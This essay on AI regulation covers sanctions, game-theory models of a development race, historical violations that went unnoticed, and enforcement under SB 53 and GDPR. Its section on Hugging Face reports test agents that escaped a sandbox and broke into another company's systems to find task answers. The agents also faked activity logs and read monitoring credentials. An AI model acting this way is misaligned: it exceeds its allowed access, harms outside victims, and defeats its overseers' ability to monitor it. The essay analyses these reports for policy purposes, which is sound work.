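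Compliance also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. A safety report that costs $2 million to prepare takes 10% of the revenue of a company with $20 million, but only 0.005% for one with $40 billion. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that some critics warn government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies' profits. California legislators partly addressed this problem with a revenue test in SB 53 that spares start-ups from the law's penalties.

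Abuse of sanctions is harder to prevent by drafting the law carefully. An official who can suspend a model could use that power against a company whose owner criticizes the government. A court might reverse the suspension, but after six months the company may already have lost its market. This risk is a good reason to keep emergency powers narrow, but a weaker objection to the fines in the American state laws, which an attorney general can obtain only by winning in court.

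### Would developers leave?

Koonin discusses a proposal to supervise AI developers the way examiners supervise banks. A bank can't easily escape its supervisor, because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. Koonin writes that an AI lab that found supervision intolerable could "relocate, distribute, or open-source". He expects the same problem with a treaty between countries, which democracies would visibly obey while authoritarian states cheated. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that regulation can sometimes control a race inside one state, but that controlling a race beyond that state is harder.

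Some relocation doesn't make a rule useless. Suppose a project has a 5% risk of a serious accident without the rule, 2% with it, and 10% in a country with weaker standards. If a share m of projects moves there, the average risk in percent is

2(1 − m) + 10m = 2 + 8m,

which exceeds 5 only if m is above 37.5%. With these invented numbers, the rule would still reduce risk if a third of all projects left.

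Leaving may also be less attractive than Koonin suggests. A developer that moved its headquarters would still be bound by the EU's rules unless it also gave up its European customers. A frontier developer would also need new data centres and chips, whose supply the United States can restrict. Publishing a model's weights is much easier than moving, but the developer would be giving away what it hoped to sell.

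Koonin adds that outsiders can't detect dangerous development anyway, since a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on rented chips, looks just like a weather forecast. But a model of that size is well below the frontier. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. With 15 trillion tokens, that comes to

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations,

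or about 6% of California's threshold. Koonin is right about small projects, but the largest training runs need sites that satellites can see.

Koonin is more convincing about politics. Few countries had any civilian reason to want nuclear weapons, but a country that gave up advanced AI would also give up better diagnoses, new drugs and economic growth. He doubts that any government could maintain such a policy for long. This is a strong objection to a lasting ban, but a much weaker one to a rule that delays each model a few weeks for testing.

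### What Koonin would do instead

Koonin would require frontier developers in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents. A government body could read these records confidentially and require developers to fix problems, but developers would not need its approval before releasing a model. He would also fund defensive measures, such as protecting critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks.

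He wants the United States to stay ahead, and calls rules that slow only Western developers "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution." He favours narrow international agreements on uses of AI with few benefits, such as helping to design biological weapons or attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. He also wants public funding for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because it could give future inspectors something to check.

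This programme would still need sanctions, because without them a developer could hide an incident from the government body or ignore its instructions. Koonin disagrees with supporters of penalties about what to punish. He would enforce honesty toward the government, but he doubts that anyone can enforce limits on capability. His wish to stay ahead is also hard to reconcile with his concern for safety, since a rival government with the same goal would have more reason to cut corners.

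### A model of the race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a mathematical model that helps to show whether a regulator could do harm by punishing unsafe development. Two developers race through W steps toward a prize B. A safe developer pays a small cost at every step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one skips the cost and moves at a higher speed, s. They share a small income at each step, and the first to finish takes the prize, or they split it if they tie.

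A developer that always cuts corners on safety has a probability R of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that cuts corners half the time has half that risk. An unsafe developer also has some chance of being found out at each step, and if it is, it earns nothing for that step.

Take s = 1.5, a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 steps, and ignore the small income along the way. Two safe developers each get 5,000 after 100 steps, or 50 per step. Two unsafe ones finish in about 67 steps, so each averages 75 per step if no disaster happens, or 75(1 − R) allowing for the risk. Safety is better for the pair when

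50 > 75(1 − R), or in general R > 1 − 1/s,

which is 0.33 for s = 1.5.

But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one wins the whole prize, worth 150(1 − R) per step, while the safe one gets almost nothing. Han and colleagues imagine a population of developers who tend to copy whoever earns more. In a large population, safety is more likely to take over if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals:

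50 + 0 > 150(1 − R) + 75(1 − R), or in general R > 1 − 1/(3s),

which is 0.78 for s = 1.5. The table gives earnings per step at three levels of risk.

| Disaster risk | Each of two safe developers | Each of two unsafe developers | Unsafe developer against a safe one | Better for the pair | What developers choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | Safe | Unsafe |
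| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Safe | Safe |

These rows show the model's three regions. Below a risk of 33%, developers take risks and are collectively better off for it. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off working safely but choose not to, so regulation could help. Above 78%, unsafe work is dangerous enough that developers avoid it even without a regulator. With five developers instead of two, the middle region extends to 94%, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones.

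The chance of being caught hardly affects these boundaries. If the shared income at each step is 4, the figure Han and colleagues use, a developer caught at every step would lose less than 270, compared with a prize of 10,000.

Detection matters more when the prize is so distant that developers care mainly about their current income. In that case, with a safety cost of 1 and no detection, two safe developers earn 1 each per step and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − R) each, so both do better by taking risks whenever R is below 50%. But developers who start safe and then copy their rival's last move tend to prevail once R is above 25%. Between 25% and 50%, developers therefore already tend to be safe when both would earn more by taking risks, and punishing unsafe work would make matters worse. This supports the sceptics, but only for a slow race.

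### Punishing every unsafe developer

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers who always work safely and punish unsafe rivals. Punishment slows both the rival and the punisher. It might involve reporting the rival to the authorities or refusing to cooperate with it.

In the middle region, punishment generally reduces unsafe development, sometimes even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. If the punishment is strong enough to stop both, neither wins the prize, so an unsafe developer gains nothing from meeting a punisher. Safety then has the advantage whenever R is above 33%, which covers the whole region where regulation could help. Above 78%, developers are safe with or without punishment.

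When the risk of disaster is below 33%, punishment that slows a rival a lot and the punisher much less leads to over-regulation. Suppose punishing cuts an unsafe rival's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's own from 1 to 0.7. The punisher then wins the race and earns about 70 per step. At a 20% risk of disaster, punishers average about 60 against an even mix of punishers and unsafe developers, while unsafe developers average only 30. Punishers therefore take over, and everyone earns 50 instead of the 60 they would have earned by taking risks.

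The same example shows how companies might abuse enforcement, since a developer that can slow a rival at so little loss to itself gains from doing so whether or not the rival is dangerous. Han and colleagues mention cyberattacks as one way a company might slow a competitor for selfish reasons, though their punishers act only against unsafe work.

Han and colleagues also tried rewards, in which safe developers helped one another move faster. Rewards did not cause over-regulation at low risk, but in the middle region they were usually no better than punishment, and often worse. They therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when there is good reason to think the risk is high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

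### Punishing only broken promises

A regulator could avoid over-regulation by punishing unsafe work only when the risk is above the 33% boundary, but it would have to know the risk. The 2021 paper proposes a way around this problem, in which the two developers can promise each other before a race to work safely. The agreement holds only if both accept. A developer that accepts and then works unsafely can be punished, while one that openly refuses is free to take risks.

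The population now includes developers who openly refuse to promise safety, cheats who promise it without meaning it, and developers who keep their promises and punish cheats but cut corners if the other side refuses to promise. At a disaster risk of 20%, two developers who promise safety and keep their word earn 50 each, while a refuser and its rival earn 60 each, so refusing earns more and nobody punishes it. At 60%, two who keep their promises still earn 50 each, but a refuser earns only 30 because its rival cuts corners too. Ignoring the cost of making the agreement, promising earns more than refusing exactly when the disaster risk is above 33%, so developers' choices show which side of that threshold they are on.

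Punishment is still necessary, because at 60% a cheat could earn 60 from a partner who trusted it. Han and colleagues found that cheats survived when punishment was inefficient, which suggests that pledges with no penalty, such as the White House accord, may fail to stop cheating.

An outside institution produced similar results. It caused over-regulation when the risk was low if it punished all unsafe developers. Punishing only broken agreements reduced unsafe development in the middle region and left honest risk-takers alone. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares these arrangements, and the following table summarizes them for s = 1.5.

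| Disaster risk | No sanctions | Sanctions for all unsafe work | Sanctions for broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Developers take risks and gain from it | Too much caution if sanctions are strong | Developers take risks and gain from it |
| 33% to 78% | Too much unsafe work | Less unsafe work | Much less unsafe work |
| Above 78% | Developers are safe | Developers are safe | Developers are safe |

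California's SB 53 also punishes broken promises, but a large developer can't openly refuse to make any. It might make a weak promise instead, and the public would learn much less from that than from an open refusal.

### Who pays for the punishing?

The volunteer's dilemma returns when competitors have to punish one another. In a hypothetical race between two safe developers and one unsafe one, the unsafe developer finishes first, after 67 steps, if no one punishes it. If one safe developer slows it to a speed of 0.5, the punisher's own speed falls to 0.7. The other safe developer then wins after 100 steps, while the punisher needs 143. Both safe developers want the unsafe one slowed, but the one that punishes it loses the prize to the other.

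In the two-developer model, punishers can become less common more gradually. When everyone is safe, there is nobody to punish, so punishers earn the same as safe developers who would never punish, and these non-punishers can become common by chance. Unsafe developers then start winning races again, until punishers return and the cycle repeats. In the version with promises, some developers also keep their word but leave the punishing to others.

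An institution avoids this problem because it isn't in the race, so punishing doesn't slow it down. Ostrom's villages similarly kept punishment from being a burden on their detectives by letting them keep the sake they collected as fines. But Han and colleagues assume that the institution punishes every broken promise, which a real authority may not do, and they leave the institution's costs for later work.

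### How much the models can tell us

The most questionable assumption is that finishing sooner is always better for everyone. Han and colleagues count earnings per step. If we count the whole prize instead, two safe developers get 5,000 each and two unsafe ones get 5,000(1 − R). Safety is then better for the pair at any level of risk, and over-regulation is impossible. Speed has social value if the prize is a new medicine, since patients benefit from getting it earlier, but much less if the race mainly decides which company gets the customers.

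The population is also unrealistic, because the simulations typically have 100 players who race repeatedly and copy the successful ones, whereas there are only a few frontier developers and they may race just once. The modeller chooses the risk of disaster, but real regulators argue about how high it is. The simulations include no states, so nobody can refuse a court's jurisdiction. The sanctions slow a developer down, which makes them more like cutting off its chip supply than fining it.

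*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most existing models assume the winner takes everything. AI development may not work like that, for example if companies share safety tests or agree to distribute exceptional profits.

People don't behave quite as the theory suggests either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers play a short version of the race with s = 1.5 and a maximum disaster risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. They expected more safe choices at 90% than at 60% but found no significant difference. In unplanned later analyses, players were more likely to cut corners after a rival did so, and falling behind also tended to encourage unsafe play. The experiment varied the risk of an accident, and executives may respond differently to a fine. Still, it suggests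 that a sanction might do more good by stopping the first developer from cutting corners than by threatening all developers equally.

### When outsiders are harmed

In the basic model, a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues also tried extending the harm to the other developer, but this made little difference in a fast race, because a safe developer that loses to an unsafe one has almost nothing for a disaster to take away.

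Harm to the public matters much more. Let V be everything society gains from a successful race, including the developers' prize, and suppose a disaster destroys V and also costs outsiders h × V. Society is better off with safe development when

V/W > s[(1 − R)V − R × hV]/W, which simplifies to R > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h).

With s = 1.5 and no harm to outsiders, this gives the original 33%.

| Harm to outsiders, as a multiple of society's gain | Disaster risk above which safety is better for society |
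|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.3% |

This harm doesn't change the developers' choices, because they don't bear it. Without sanctions, they still cut corners until the risk reaches 78%. If a disaster would harm outsiders ten times as much as success benefits society, regulation could therefore help at any risk between 3% and 78%, and the region where sceptics are right to fear over-regulation almost disappears. V already includes the benefits that Koonin emphasizes, so he would need to show that they are large compared with the possible harm.

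A fine can't make developers take all of this harm into account, since the damage may exceed what they could pay, as *From Principles to Rules* (2024) warns. The public also can't rely on developers' fear of dying in the same disaster. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would hit every competitor equally, but raising the risk does not stop the race.

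Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic. In their model, two firms can slow down at any time, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. They find that racing can't last if the danger is high enough. But the firms may tolerate a lot of danger first. If racing at full speed makes their profits grow by 10% a year, and safety research advances half as fast as they can, both prefer racing to keeping pace with safety until the risk of disaster reaches

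(1 − 0.5) × 10% = 5% a year,

or about 39% over a decade. Restraint is harder still if the firms can hide their latest models from each other.

Harm to outsiders also weakens the case for voluntary promises. Suppose the disaster risk is 10% and outsiders would lose ten times society's gain. Two unsafe developers earn 67.5 each per step, compared with 50 if both are safe, so they would refuse to promise safety, and nobody would punish them because they had broken no promise. Society would want them to be safe, so it would need a rule that applied whether or not they agreed to it.

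## Are violations noticed?

A rule that binds developers whether or not they agree to it works only if someone notices when they break it. Every argument for penalties also depends on this, from Becker's large fines to Koonin's plan to punish only dishonesty toward the government. But a Soviet weapons programme, a Soviet whaling fleet and a German carmaker each broke well-known rules for at least seven years, and the people responsible for checking never raised the alarm. These cases show how violations can go unnoticed, but they are too extreme to show how often that happens.

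### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organization that outwardly made civilian medicines and vaccines. The cover was plausible because the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and the convention permits defensive research.

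In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected an accident at a nearby military laboratory but couldn't prove it, and some American scientists believed the Soviet explanation was plausible for years. In the early 1990s, a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson finally mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

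By then an insider had exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its work. Soviet officials still denied the programme when American and British experts toured four sites in January 1991. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, about seventeen years after the convention took effect.

Inspections might have exposed it sooner, but they can miss violations. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from international inspectors until 1991. Negotiators spent years on a plan to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001.

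### Soviet whaling

Under the whaling convention of 1946, governments limited their catches and protected some species completely. Every factory ship had to carry at least two inspectors so that one could always be on duty. The government whose flag the ship flew appointed and paid the inspectors.

The Soviet government also owned its whaling fleets and set their production targets, and crews earned bonuses for exceeding them. From 1948, the fleets killed protected whales in huge numbers and the Soviet Union reported false figures, which the inspectors did not correct. The biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham later estimated that Soviet whalers killed about 534,000 whales and left about 180,000 of them, roughly a third, out of the official reports. The reports were much less accurate for some species, such as humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere, where the fleets killed more than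 48,000 and reported fewer than 3,000.

Biologists in Australia and New Zealand saw humpback numbers collapse in the early 1960s, faster than the reported catches could explain. But the International Whaling Commission relied on figures from governments and had no count of its own. Its members discussed for years whether to put foreign observers on whaling ships, and started doing so only in 1972, when most of the cheating stopped.

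The secret lasted much longer, until Yeltsin's environmental adviser, Alexey Yablokov, told a scientific conference in 1993 that the official figures were false. Soviet biologists who had sailed with the fleets had kept some of the real records, which allowed researchers to reconstruct the catch.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American law limits the nitrogen oxides that cars emit and forbids devices that weaken a car's emission controls outside official tests. Carmakers ran these tests themselves in laboratories, using a published procedure, and the EPA repeated some of them. Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected when a car was being tested and ran the emission controls properly only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

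Engineers at West Virginia University discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had hired them to measure emissions from three diesel cars on the road, hoping to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones. Two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, while a BMW mostly met it. After the engineers published their results in May 2014, the EPA and California's air regulator questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, when it needed the regulators' approval to sell its 2016 models.

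The EPA could already seek up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars in its first notice. If cheating was worth $1 billion to Volkswagen (an invented figure), then by the rule p × F ≥ g, an $18 billion fine should have deterred the company unless it put its chance of paying below 1/18, or about 6%. Volkswagen may have expected a court to impose much less than the maximum. Still, a road test it couldn't anticipate would probably have deterred it more than a higher maximum fine.

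### How Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which plan and carry out long series of actions by themselves, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. According to Tom's Hardware, the test had roughly 900 tasks, each requiring a model to turn a known software bug into a working attack. Instead of solving them, the agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers.

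The main attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13, according to OpenAI's technical report, as cited by Fortune (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On July 16, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack, but it did not identify whose system it was.

The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, and on July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly on July 21.

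The activity leading up to the attack began in May, and OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The agents had also interfered with the means of catching them. They faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face had its own monitoring, so it didn't have to rely on OpenAI's.

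Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The scandal may have made them look harder, or made it easier to admit what they already knew. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that California and federal officials can't tell how often this has happened at companies that kept quiet.

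### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The law requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Condition in SB 53 | Did the Hugging Face attack meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No |
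| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | No |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The law's drafters listed cyberattacks that AI systems carry out without human supervision as one route to catastrophe. But such an attack becomes reportable as a catastrophe only after it has done enormous damage.

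Only the category for deception could have covered the attack. Arnold and Llerena (2026) consider its conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, though in July it wasn't clear whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for evaluations arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception. KQED reads the exception as covering OpenAI's test, but the statutory text in AGORA exempts only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior."

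The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because the attack hurt nobody and did limited financial damage. Arnold and Llerena are therefore unsure whether the law's conditions were met. The faked logs, which investigators described about two weeks after Snow spoke, strengthen the case that the agents were deceptive but don't establish whether the agents made a catastrophe materially more likely.

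Arnold and Llerena object that a developer has to report an incident only once it knows how dangerous the incident was, even though the purpose of reporting is to find that out. Legislators made this problem worse to satisfy opponents of the bill. They limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and also dropped a requirement for independent audits (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

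The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable, since an office swamped with trivial reports might miss a serious one. But a report needs little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies, so California could ask for many more without burdening developers much.

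A lower threshold would not have exposed this attack sooner. The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so OpenAI would have had until August 4 to report something it had already announced on July 21. But a lower threshold might have brought earlier warning signs to light. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, as Mission Local reported. If OpenAI knew about the hijacking at the time, a duty to report it could have alerted California two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

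SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report when they release a model, but this wouldn't have covered the unreleased model that took part in the attack. OpenAI (2026) described the model as an internal research prototype it never intended to release. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. However, a developer can propose a different schedule, and the summaries are only as reliable as the developer's own assessments.

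The state has no routine way to check any of this. ARI warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the Attorney General would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and suspicion. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

### What OpenAI asked lawmakers to change

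On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behavior that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

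A developer can't report incidents it hasn't discovered, and under SB 53 as it stands, a developer that doesn't look for them has fewer to report. A duty to monitor addresses this weakness, which a lower reporting threshold would leave in place. But OpenAI's definition is narrow too. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not agents that broke only into their developer's own systems. The developer would also do the monitoring, so the state would still need a way to check that it was monitoring properly.

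OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which was vetoed, and didn't support SB 53 until Newsom signed it. Its request came in the last days of California's legislative session, when lawmakers had little time to act. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks eighteen days earlier. This history doesn't make the proposal worse, but it makes the proposal weak evidence that OpenAI would welcome closer oversight. In September, OpenAI's global affairs chief also called for mandatory national safety requirements (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

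On November 18, Newsom released recommendations that would go further. They would require developers to report more kinds of incidents and undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Independent testers would provide the outside check that OpenAI's proposal lacks, but the legislature would first have to enact the recommendations.

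### Regulators that can look but not act

Other governments have similar gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, bills, guidance and strategies from the EU and nineteen countries, but not the United States or China. Five of the nine bodies it classes as dedicated AI regulators have no enforcement powers. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds.

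The five bodies without powers are the safety institutes of Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany and India, and it may be unfair to call them regulators. The British institute tests models that companies choose to submit. Companies may be more open with a tester that can't punish them, just as nursing home staff told more to Braithwaite's friendlier inspectors. In July 2026, the institute reported nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unauthorized action against real systems or people. But it can't make a developer change a model, so its findings have no effect unless the developer cooperates or another authority acts.

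Most of the rules don't specify how anyone would discover a violation. Schwab and colleagues found 127 provisions that prohibit some use, capability or outcome of AI, and 56% of them don't specify who would notice a breach. Of the rest, only 14% identify a monitor other than the party being regulated. That comes to

0.44 × 0.14 ≈ 6%,

or about eight of the 127. Absolute bans do worse than conditional ones, with 27 of 39 naming no means of detection, because many of them are in criminal statutes or ethics charters that depend on complaints or ordinary policing.

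These figures describe what the documents contain, not what officials do. Police can investigate a crime even if no clause requires them to, and an official monitor may do nothing.

Schwab and colleagues also argue that a reporting duty is enforceable only if it specifies who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens to those who don't file one. Only three provisions in their survey state both a deadline and a consequence. The EU's duty for the most capable general-purpose models carries fines but requires reports only "without undue delay", so developers can dispute whether a report is late. California's SB 53 specifies all four elements for large developers, but the state received no report of the Hugging Face attack because the trigger was too narrow to cover it.

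### Why the checks fail

The whaling commission and the California authorities both relied on self-reporting, which gives violators control over the evidence against them. Self-reporting worked for sulphur dioxide because continuous monitors gave power plant owners little control over what was recorded. An AI developer, by contrast, decides what to test, how closely to watch its agents and whether an event counts as an incident.

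Cloud bills and satellite images provide independent evidence about compute, but neither would show that AI agents had escaped from a test. Detecting violations of rules about how models behave will therefore depend more on whistleblowers, victims and inspectors with access to a developer's logs.

**Narrow definitions** let a violator pass the check without meeting the rule's purpose. Volkswagen's cars passed the official test, and a developer could prepare a model for an evaluation whose contents it knew in advance. Definitions can also exclude warnings that seem minor on their own. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 and the EU AI Act that found neither law requires developers to report near misses or has a way to combine related incidents that each fall below the threshold.

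Arnold and Llerena suggest a broad definition of an incident for brief notices and keeping the narrow one for more burdensome disclosures. They would also let an agency revise the definition as it learns which incidents matter. This would be better than asking legislators to predict the next incident, but developers would still have an incentive to interpret any definition in their own favour.

Soviet whaling shows that inspections can fail when inspectors depend on the people they inspect. The arrival of foreign observers in 1972 suggests that independent inspectors help, but whales were also becoming scarce by then, and some of the observers came from other whaling countries.

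Outside investigators depend on AI developers for access. OpenAI invited two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited their review to June 26 through July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated. They still published important findings, including the faked logs, but they could not establish what OpenAI knew and when.

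One recent California law creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence, and another sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems. But even a financially independent auditor can learn little if the developer decides which records it sees. Schwab and colleagues note that outside evaluators already complain of inconsistent access and of having days rather than weeks to test a model.

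### How to tell whether detection has improved

The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of whether violations are noticed. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The rise could mean that AI caused more incidents, that people noticed a larger share of them, or both.

California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents, due from January 2027, will be hard to interpret for the same reason. It will cover only incidents that meet SB 53's definition, in anonymous and aggregated form. If it lists none, readers won't know whether none occurred, developers missed them, or all fell below the threshold.

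Knowing who discovered each incident, and how quickly, would be more informative. OpenAI identified its agents' role twelve days after the main attack began, and the victim had noticed the intrusion first. If developers began to find such incidents within hours, before anyone outside was affected, that would be good evidence of progress. SB 53 requires the state's reporting form to ask for the date of an incident, but not when or how the developer discovered it.

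Regulators could also test detection directly. An independent team could stage harmless violations without warning the monitoring staff, then count how many the staff catch. If they caught 14 out of 20, the estimated detection rate would be 70%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. Narrowing the estimate to within about ten percentage points would take around 80 tests. Staged violations may also be easier to catch than real ones, because the team can include only the tricks it knows.

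Another method estimates how many real violations everyone missed, using the overlap between two sources. Biologists count fish in a lake this way. Suppose inspectors find 20 violations in a year, whistleblowers report 15, and 6 appear on both lists. The whistleblowers knew of 6 of the inspectors' 20, or 30%. If they also knew of 30% of all violations, the total would be

15 / 0.3 = 50.

The two sources together found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different violations, so they missed about 21. This estimate is reliable only if the sources are independent. If both tend to find the same conspicuous cases, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. For example, if inspectors and whistleblowers both rely on a developer's logs, detection could look much better than it is.

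## Do authorities have the means and the will to act?

Both companies announced OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face within days, so nobody had to uncover it. Authorities in California, Washington and Brussels then had to decide how to respond. An authority may fail to act because it lacks the means (staff, money and legal powers) or the will. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which, since officials who don't want to pursue a case can blame their workload.

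The difference matters because each problem needs its own remedy. Suppose an authority learns of 20 violations a year, has staff to pursue 10, and is willing to pursue only a fifth of those it could handle. The probability that it acts on a given violation is

r = 0.2 × 10/20 = 10%.

Doubling its staff would raise r to 20%. Making it fully willing, with the same staff, would raise r to 50%.

### Ireland and Europe's data protection law

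The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on the use of personal data, is the closest precedent for the EU AI Act. Since May 2018 it has allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. National authorities enforce it, and a company operating across the EU deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its European headquarters. For Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, that country is Ireland.

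By January 2026, European authorities had imposed about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Ireland's Data Protection Commission imposed about €4 billion of this, but by its own figures it had collected only about €20 million, or 0.5%.

Most of the rest is under appeal and could still be collected. Under Irish law, the commission can't collect a fine until a court confirms it, so a company keeps its money while it appeals. The commission fined WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021, after an investigation that began in 2018. In February 2026, the EU's highest court was still deciding which decisions WhatsApp could challenge, and it sent the case back to a lower court.

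The investigations were slow too. On the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian campaign group noyb filed complaints about how Facebook and Instagram obtained users' consent. The Irish commission issued its decisions in January 2023, more than four and a half years later.

A lack of money explains some of the delay. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had a budget of about €12 million in 2018 and about €28 million in 2024. Meta takes in the larger amount as revenue in under two hours. But a lack of money can't explain the size of the fines that the commission wanted to impose. When other national authorities object to an Irish draft decision, the European Data Protection Board, which includes all of them, can overrule it, as it did in several of the largest cases.

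| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, informing users (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, legal basis for advertising (2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

Irish officials had already finished these investigations, so more staff wouldn't have made the drafts tougher. The commission may have sincerely disagreed about the law. In the transfers case, it argued that ordering Meta to stop was enough and that a fine would be disproportionate. But every difference made the commission's draft more lenient, and Ireland depends heavily on taxes from American technology companies. In 2025, its government also appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of the three commissioners. None of this proves that anyone pressured the commission, but I think it makes a lack of will the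 more likely explanation for the lenient drafts.

To address the delays, the EU adopted a regulation in late 2025 that normally gives the lead authority 15 months to investigate a cross-border case. It applies from April 2027 and doesn't change who pays what during an appeal.

### The AI Office's first months

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, so no developer can benefit from a lenient national authority. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that national authorities enforce most of the act's other rules. The Commission should also find it easier to collect fines, because an appeal to the EU's courts doesn't normally suspend payment. In competition cases, companies that appeal usually pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

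The office used its new powers for the first time on August 29, 2026, less than four weeks after they took effect. According to Mondaq, it sent two sets of binding requests for information. One set concerned safety, including how companies protect their models, give outside evaluators access and monitor models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

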